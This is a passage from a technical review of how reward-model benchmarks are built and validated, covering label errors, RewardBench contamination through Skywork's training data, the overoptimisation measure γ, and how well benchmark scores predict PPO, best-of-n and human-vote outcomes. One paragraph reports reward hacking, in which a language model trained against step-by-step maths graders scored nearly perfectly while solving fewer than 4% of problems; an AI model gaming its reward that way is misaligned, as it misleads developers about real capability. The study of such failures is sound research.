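The 18.4% figure is more worrying because, if it held for the whole test set, about 1,570 labels would be wrong by Gemini's standard, and the flags would cover only a small part of them. But that standard may be too strict. When Song and colleagues repeated the check with Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 4 Maverick, all three models agreed on only 48% of the pairs. At least two of them confirmed 118 of the errors, and all three confirmed 38.

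Three other language models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of the full test set. They disagreed on 73 to 83% of the 191 confirmed errors and on 87 to 95% of the unanimous 38. This supports the audit, but language models may share a view of what makes a good answer that the original annotators did not hold, and no people re-read the test pairs to check.

Removing the 191 pairs with confirmed errors raised one trained model's overall accuracy only modestly, from 68.5% to 69.2%. That gain would matter in a close ranking, but most of the model's disagreements with the benchmark have other causes, such as its own mistakes, reasonable differences of opinion or errors that the audit missed.

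### How benchmark prompts reach the training data

A benchmark with perfect labels can still mislead if its items, or close copies of them, are in a system's training data. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident because many benchmarks take their prompts from older public datasets, and developers of reward models collect training data from the same sources. RewardBench, for example, includes items from LLMBar, and some of LLMBar's prompts come from Alpaca, a popular training set.

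The best-documented case involves Skywork, a company whose reward models led the RewardBench ranking in 2024. Nathan Lambert (natolambert), who led the work on RewardBench, announced in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* that some of the top models had trained on data that unintentionally overlapped with the benchmark. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives the company's account. About 5,000 of the affected prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a collection that Llama 3.1 405B had written. The Magpie method gives a language model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continues by inventing a user's request. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had trained on the overlapping prompts and was reproducing them.

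Skywork's data were not unusual in overlapping with RewardBench. A script searched three training sets for runs of seven to 13 words that also appear in RewardBench prompts, and the table shows how many prompts matched each set.

| Training set | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts that match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, original | 673 | 5,402 |
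| Skywork 80K, cleaned | 460 | 445 |

The cleaning removed more than nine tenths of the matching training prompts, but two thirds of the affected RewardBench prompts still had at least one match. Liu and colleagues think the remaining matches are probably harmless.

They then retrained their two reward models on the cleaned data. The smaller one's RewardBench score rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and the larger one's from 93.8% to 94.3%. Removing every match made almost no further difference. If the overlap had been inflating the scores, removing it should have lowered them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the removed pairs may have reflected preferences that differ from RewardBench's.

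Only the prompts overlapped, which probably also matters. The Magpie pairs contained Llama's answers, ranked by another reward model, so Skywork's models had seen the questions but not which of RewardBench's answers was gold. A half-point difference is also little more than chance would produce. The result suggests that shared prompts alone do limited damage, but it doesn't show what happens when answers and labels leak as well.

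*Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, a blog post, is more sceptical and treats the episode as evidence that the Skywork team knows how to select public data that do well on a popular benchmark. Developers who try many mixtures of data and keep the one with the highest score will gradually fit the benchmark's quirks, even if no items are copied. Liu and colleagues themselves reported unreleased models that scored up to 96.8%, and said it was unclear whether this reflected overfitting or better rewards.

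### Searching for copies

The usual check looks for runs of identical words, known as n-grams, and its results depend heavily on the length of the run. The train question reads "A train covers 180 km in 2.5 hours. What is its average speed in metres per second?" Suppose the training data contain "A train takes 2.5 hours to cover 180 km. What is its average speed in metres per second?" The longest run they share is the final nine words. A search for 13 words in a row would miss this copy, while a search for seven would find it. But the seven-word search would also flag a question about a bird that flies 900 metres in a minute if it ended with the same nine words.

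Builders can reduce the risk of leakage by using unpublished prompts. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unreleased questions that real users put to chatbots, collected through WildChat. The safety prompts come from an existing benchmark. Malik and colleagues used classifiers and manual inspection to select about 3,000 prompts and assign them to domains, then narrowed these down with further manual checks.

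Malik and colleagues also compared their prompts with twenty widely used tests of language models and made sure that there was no overlap. Developers want to know whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well a language model trained with it will do on other tests. If the benchmark shares prompts with those tests, the two results may agree because the questions are the same. The check did not cover the preference data used to train reward models. RewardBench 2 is also now public, so its prompts can reach new training sets, as the old ones did.

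*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) takes an easier precaution by drawing some of its test items from the validation portions of existing datasets, which developers usually leave out of training. This makes it less likely that models have already seen those items, but only if developers keep the validation data out of training.

### Agreement with wrong labels as a warning sign

Outsiders often can't search a model's training data because the developer hasn't released it, but they can use wrong labels to look for contamination instead. A good judge that has never seen the benchmark should often reject a gold answer that is wrong, while a judge that has memorised the labels will choose it anyway.

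Land and Bikel compared how often six reward models chose the gold answer on the preference items that their method had flagged. Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B chose it 78% of the time, while its peers averaged 38%. Such a high rate is not typical of reward models, since most of the others stayed within the range of ordinary language models. The Skywork model did not stand out on the multiple-choice science and mathematics tests.

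If memorisation were the whole explanation, it would have to be extensive. Suppose the model has memorised a share m of the labels and otherwise behaves like its peers. Then

m + (1 − m) × 0.38 = 0.78

which gives m = 0.65. Memorising that share of a whole benchmark would lift a judge with a true accuracy of 60% to 86%.

A more innocent explanation is that the model learned the same labelling habits as the benchmarks without having seen their items. If GPT-4's bias toward long answers shaped both a benchmark's labels and a reward model's training data, the model will repeat some of the benchmark's mistakes. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that they collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained the models on 26 million of them. Over 99% of the pool contains text by language models. The models could easily have picked up shared habits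 from this data, as well as accidental copies of benchmark items.

Part of the gap may reflect a strength of the Skywork model, whose scores depend much less on length and formatting than those of earlier reward models. For this reason, it scored 86.5%, far above earlier models, on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the gold answer is short and plain. These comparisons supply about 30% of the flagged preference items. A model that always scores a short correct answer above a detailed one with an error will agree with many labels that Land and Bikel consider wrong. But this can't easily explain the whole gap. If the Skywork model chose the gold answer on all of the flagged hard comparisons and its peers did so on 38%, the difference would add about 19 points to its overall agreement, roughly half of the gap.

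To limit contamination, Liu and colleagues removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a prompt from any of the benchmarks they used. They then searched both prompts and answers for shared runs as short as five words, used a language model to filter out false alarms, and found no further contamination. This is the strongest evidence against copied items, although Land and Bikel could not verify it because Skywork has not released the training data for this generation of models. The search also does not test whether benchmark scores influenced the choice of data and methods.

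Song and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that training on a wrong label once is not enough. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for one pass on the HH-RLHF training set. Near the end, the model agreed with the label on 71% of ordinary pairs but on only 41% of the pairs that Gemini had marked as mislabelled, though it trained on both. The many correctly labelled pairs seem to have outweighed the errors. If reward models learn in a similar way, 78% agreement would require either repeated copies of the same items or a consistent labelling pattern across much of the data.

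New versions of the mislabelled items could help show whether a reward model memorised the wrong labels or picked up a more general habit. For example, the train question with 25 m/s wrongly labelled as gold could use a distance of 270 km instead of 180 km. The correct answer would then be 30 m/s, and the same mistake, dividing by 2 hours instead of 2.5, would give 37.5 m/s. Memorising the old label would not lead a model to prefer 37.5 m/s, but a general habit, such as favouring the style in which the wrong answer is written, probably would.

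## Whether careful construction makes scores more informative

Even a benchmark free of giveaways, leaks and wrong labels can be a poor guide to what will happen when developers use a reward model. Researchers have compared benchmark scores with three outcomes: how good the answers are that the reward model picks from a set of samples, how good a language model becomes after training on the reward model's scores, and how often people share the reward model's preferences. Benchmark scores predict the quality of the picked answers fairly well, but the results of training are much harder to predict.

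### Measuring overoptimisation

The results of training are hard to predict because training exploits the reward model's mistakes. The reward can keep rising while real quality levels off or falls, which is called overoptimisation. *Reward Under Attack* describes an extreme case, in which a language model trained against graders that score mathematics step by step got nearly perfect scores while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

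Best-of-n sampling can go wrong in the same way, since a larger set of samples is more likely to include an answer that the reward model overrates. Kim and colleagues used this in 2025 to measure overoptimisation. A language model wrote 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 school competition problems. The researchers recorded how often the reward model's favourite among n answers was correct, for different values of n. They plotted the results against x, the square root of

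KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which measures how far selection shifts the language model's output from what it would normally write. For one sample x is 0, and for 1,024 it is about 2.4. They then fitted a curve of the form x(α − βx), which rises at first and can later fall. The degree of overoptimisation is

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

where g is the curve for the reward model, f is the curve for ideal selection, which picks a correct answer whenever there is one, and k is the largest x. Both curves start at zero, so they describe the gain over a single sample. In an invented example, f(x) = x(0.30 − 0.05x) and g(x) = x(0.20 − 0.06x), which gives these gains in accuracy:

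| | 1 sample | 43 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal selection | 0 | 36 points | 43 points |
| Reward model | 0 | 17 points | 13 points |

Here γ is 0.53. As long as g stays below f, γ is the share of the possible gain that the reward model misses. A value of 0 is ideal, and 1 means that the reward model does no better on average than picking at random. A reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones therefore also gets a γ of about 1, so γ can be high without a rise and fall like the one in the example.

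Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so a small benchmark that predicted it would save a lot of computing.

### Sixteen versions of one benchmark

To find out how to design such a benchmark, Kim and colleagues built 16 versions from the same mathematics problems. The versions differ in who wrote the gold answers and distractors, how many there are, and how the comparisons are counted. They ran 14 reward models on every version, nine that score whole answers and five that score each step. For each version they report r², the squared correlation between the scores and γ, which ranges from 0, when a straight-line fit to the scores explains none of the variation in γ, to 1, when it explains all of it.

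The table shows 11 of the versions, with γ measured on answers by MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a small mathematics model. "Rewritten" means GPT-4o turned the human solution into a step-by-step one.

| Gold answers | Distractors | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| Human | One by GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| Human | One by a random model | 0.25 |
| Rewritten | One by GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 |
| Rewritten | One by Gemma 2 27B | 0.50 |
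| Rewritten | One by Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.68 |
| Rewritten | One by a random model | 0.82 |
| Rewritten | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 |
| Rewritten | Three by random models | 0.92 |
| Rewritten | Nine by random models | 0.94 |
| One GPT-4o answer in three styles | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.41 |
| Three by random models | Three by random models | 0.94 |

The first row is RewardBench's design, in which human and machine solutions differ greatly in length. Its scores barely predict γ. Replacing only the gold answers or only the distractors raises r² a little, while replacing both raises it to 0.82. This is the most direct evidence that removing differences in style makes a benchmark more informative.

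Three styles of one GPT-4o distractor give an r² of only 0.21, far below a single distractor by a random model, even though GPT-4o also wrote the gold answers. The RM-Bench design, with three styles on both sides, reaches 0.41. Counting only the comparisons in which both answers have the same style reduces that to 0.34, so the mixed-style comparisons are not lowering the r².

Kim and colleagues conclude that rewording one answer adds little and that a benchmark needs answers from many models. But their comparison of three restyled distractors with three by random models changes both the number of different mistakes and the models that wrote them. The versions with one distractor by one model help separate these effects. Across four such models, r² ranged from 0.50 to 0.75. A mixture of models does better than any of the four alone, but the choice of model also matters a lot. GPT-4o's mistakes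 may be unlike those of the small model whose answers the reward models had to choose among. Gemma 2 27B, probably the strongest of the four, had the lowest r², which fits this explanation but is far from proof.

These figures are imprecise because they come from 14 reward models. The 95% confidence interval for an r² of 0.82 runs from about 0.5 to 0.94, which is too wide to conclude that three distractors are better than one. The larger differences are more reliable, and they also appear when Llama 3 8B writes the answers (0.01 for the RewardBench design, 0.60 for one random distractor, 0.07 for three styles and 0.74 for three random distractors), although the reward models are the same.

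### The closest match to γ is not the best predictor of training

A developer cares about γ only if it predicts results. For six of the reward models, the table compares γ with the accuracy of MetaMATH-Mistral-7B on MATH500 when the reward model picks the best of 64 answers, and with the Mistral model's accuracy after training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

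| Reward model | γ | Best of 64 (%) | After PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 0.42 | 56.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.46 | 52.8 | 30.2 |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 0.60 | 46.0 | 29.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.75 | 39.4 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM | 0.78 | 37.8 | 27.2 |
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 0.99 | 26.2 | 26.0 |

γ predicts the best-of-64 results on these problems almost by definition, because it comes from the same procedure. It is more impressive that it also predicts them on a different test, a translated Chinese college entrance exam. Kim and colleagues report an r² above 0.7 between γ and the results of PPO as well. But the best and worst PPO results are only about 4 points apart, and on 500 problems each has a margin of error of about 4 points.

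The versions that best matched γ were not the best predictors of PPO results. One version had an r² above 0.83 with the PPO results, while another, whose r² with γ was close to 0.9, had an r² of only 0.74 with them. Kim and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They advise benchmark builders to use γ as a check and not to maximise agreement with it.

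A more mundane reason may be that γ is based on picking one winner, while PPO learns from the scores of all the answers it samples. The versions closest to γ count an item as correct only if the gold answer beats every distractor, so the average over all pairs may suit PPO better. The gap could also be due to chance, since the researchers had PPO results for only nine or ten reward models per language model.

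### Correlations for published benchmarks

Three benchmark papers report tests of their own scores against later results. The table gives the correlations, which must be squared for comparison with the r² values above.

| Benchmark | Outcome | Reward models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Test scores after PPO | 4 | 0.55 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | Human votes after training | 9 | 0.77 |
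| RewardBench 2 | Test scores with best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 |

These figures can't be used to rank the benchmarks, because the outcomes and reward models differ. The evidence for RM-Bench is the weakest. The abstract of *RM-Bench* calls its correlation of 0.55 strong, but the p-value is 0.07, which is consistent with a sample of 12 points, presumably four reward models in three subjects. RewardBench's correlation in the same comparison was 0.21, but with so few points, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, which was reasonable but gave them some freedom in how they calculated the correlation.

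Frick and colleagues went further and had people judge models trained using the reward models. Nine reward models each ranked 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a reinforcement learning loop. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models. Four of the nine trained models rated no higher than the original Llama. The ratings imply that the best of the nine would beat the worst in about 56% of votes.

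Scores on the part of the benchmark that uses earlier Chatbot Arena votes as labels predicted these ratings best. Scores on questions with verifiable answers predicted them less well. But when the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the vote-based scores became slightly less predictive, while the scores on verifiable questions did not. Old votes may predict new ones partly because the voters like the same style. A benchmark that removes style cues could therefore predict popularity less well but measure correctness better.

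The 0.77 correlation is probably somewhat too high, because Frick and colleagues tested many combinations of measures and subjects on the same nine reward models to see which worked. Even without that problem, the 95% interval with nine models is about 0.2 to 0.95. They also found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the ratings, but they had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, and a benchmark is unlikely to predict differences among systems it scores almost equally.

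Malik and colleagues have the largest sample, with 113 reward models. Each model chose among 16 answers that Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, gave to each question in seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average score on these tests, and its factuality items were the most predictive. Many of the reward models are variants that the team trained itself, so the 113 cases aren't independent.

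The results were different when Malik and colleagues used the reward models for training. They ran PPO with 17 of them, each time starting from the same language model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with very low scores on RewardBench 2 gave poor results. Those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 raised the average by about the same amount, to around 60.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse in PPO when they had been built on a different language model from the one being trained, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tulu. Training a reward model on prompts unlike those used in PPO also hurt. The best reward model therefore depends on the language model it will train, which a ranking can't show. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model on their own language model instead of downloading the top-ranked one.

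### Equal accuracy, different results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the link between accuracy and results in a setting where they knew the true preferences. They trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels reversed for each. Each took a turn as the true standard, with the other nine as imperfect copies, which makes 90 combinations. For each combination they measured

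(J(copy) − J(start)) / (J(standard) − J(start))

where J is the average score that the standard gives to a language model's answers: at the start, after optimising for the copy, or after optimising for the standard itself. A value of 1 means that nothing was lost by using the copy.

The copies' accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this measure at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. But copies with similar accuracy could still lead to very different results. The reward models differed only in their training labels, so the correlation might well be weaker among reward models from different developers.

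Judges with similar benchmark scores can have very different effects when used to train a model. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that explain their preference before giving it. Their scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, were within 0.6 points of each other. The researchers used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. But the model's average score on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

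Lai and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro compare the judges' explanations with reference explanations. This can reveal correct verdicts given for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. On RewardBench 2, the explanation missed the real reason in 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. On the other two benchmarks, the rates were about 60% and 40%. A benchmark with no cues to the correct answer should make such verdicts rarer, but checking the explanations is another way to catch them.

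This explanation for the collapse is plausible, but the evidence comes from one pair of judges, and the reason a judge gives may not be what determined its verdict. Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked first when the researchers scored judges this way, also wrote the reference explanations.

Mistakes can also differ in how much harm they do. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified form of training in which an answer with probability p and reward r gains ground at the rate

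p × (r − V)

where V is the average reward over all answers. The table applies this to the train question. The answer "72 km/h" earns half a point because it ignores the requested unit, and the last two columns show what happens if the reward model wrongly gives it nothing.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Rate | Reward with error | Rate with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 5% | 1 | +0.036 | 1 | +0.048 |
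| 72 km/h | 45% | 0.5 | +0.101 | 0 | −0.023 |
| 25 m/s | 50% | 0 | −0.138 | 0 | −0.025 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre answer's probability grows fastest because that answer is already common. Shang and colleagues prove that training can get stuck on such answers for an arbitrarily long time. The mistaken reward prevents this and helps the best answer's probability grow faster. A benchmark that paired "72 km/h" with "25 m/s" would still count the mistaken reward as an error. Other mistakes make no difference, such as those about answers that the language model almost never writes.

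The researchers designed versions of accuracy that give harmful mistakes more weight. These usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still poorly. The weights depend on which answers the language model tends to write, so a fixed benchmark can't weight mistakes correctly for every developer. Malik and colleagues give the same warning for a different reason.

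### Other subjects

Kim and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on code and safety, with nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. They used three gold answers and three distractors from various models. In code, the result was encouraging, as this design predicted the best-of-16 results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. In safety, its rank correlation with the results was above 0.6, while RM-Bench's scores had a strong negative correlation with them. The safety finding is inconclusive because, with nine reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 before it is clearly more than chance, and because GPT-4o-mini graded the safety results.

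The later evidence is also mixed. Ma and colleagues compared scores on Personalized RewardBench, where the gold answer is the one that suits a particular user, with best-of-n and PPO results. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37 respectively, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older benchmarks of personal preferences. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, for which even 0.8 would not be statistically significant. The paper also reports about 0.92 on NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to placing the best systems near the top.

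The outcome measure can also be flawed. *PRMB* compares rankings of reward models for counselling with the quality of the replies they pick, but it measures quality with BERTScore, which compares a reply's wording with a reference text. *PRMB* acknowledges that BERTScore doesn't fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate. A benchmark could therefore agree closely with BERTScore and still favour bad counselling.

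Robotics provides a clearer success. *RoboReward* (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models to score videos of simulated robots, and found that the models with smaller errors on unseen videos also trained better robots. The test and the robot training used the same simulated environment, so the test closely matched the intended use.

### Whether matched pairs are too artificial

Frick and colleagues' argument for natural errors is also an objection to matched pairs, because such pairs may never occur when a reward model is in use. Real attempts at the train question differ in their approach and may contain several mistakes, so two solutions that are identical except for the numbers would be rare.

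But unmatched pairs can be even less realistic. A reward model used in training compares answers by one language model to the same prompt, and these usually have much the same style. It doesn't have to choose between a terse human solution and a wordy one by GPT-4. Matching style by selecting natural answers therefore brings a benchmark closer to actual use. The objection applies mainly to matching by editing.

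A benchmark also doesn't need to use answers from the language model that a developer plans to train. Wen and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B. For best-of-n, the rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.64 with Llama's own answers and 0.75 with RewardBench's original ones. For PPO, it was 0.65 and 0.61. The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the gold answers were among the best available and the distractors were of middling quality. This favours distractors that are good answers with a flaw over obviously bad ones, at least for training.

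The prompts also need to be realistic. In the same study, accuracy on mathematics items had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, while the correlations for accuracy on other subjects were only 0.24 to 0.34. The mathematics items lost this advantage with PPO, perhaps because training on one subject affects the others.

Training also changes the answers a reward model has to score, and long wrong answers may be rare at the start but common later. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reward model led the language model to write longer and longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. The paper notes that a higher RewardBench score did not always mean better results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, and that vulnerability to this kind of exploitation mattered more. RM-Bench's hard comparisons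 test for this weakness in advance by pairing a short correct answer with a long or heavily formatted wrong one. In RM-Bench's own experiment, which covered only four reward models, those that were more accurate on the hard chat comparisons produced language models that relied less on style.

More answers per prompt make a test more like best-of-n sampling, but the benefit is modest. When Wen and colleagues went from two answers to five, the rank correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With the total number of answers fixed, more answers per prompt were generally better than more prompts. With a fixed budget for human comparisons, the advantage shrank quickly for best-of-n and was insignificant for PPO.

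Kim and colleagues did not compare planted errors with natural ones, so their experiment does not fully answer the objection. A further version could pair each gold answer with edited copies that contain different mistakes but share the same style. If its r² were close to the 0.92 found with three distractors written by random models, the variety of mistakes would matter more than the variety of authors, and builders could get that variety by planting errors.
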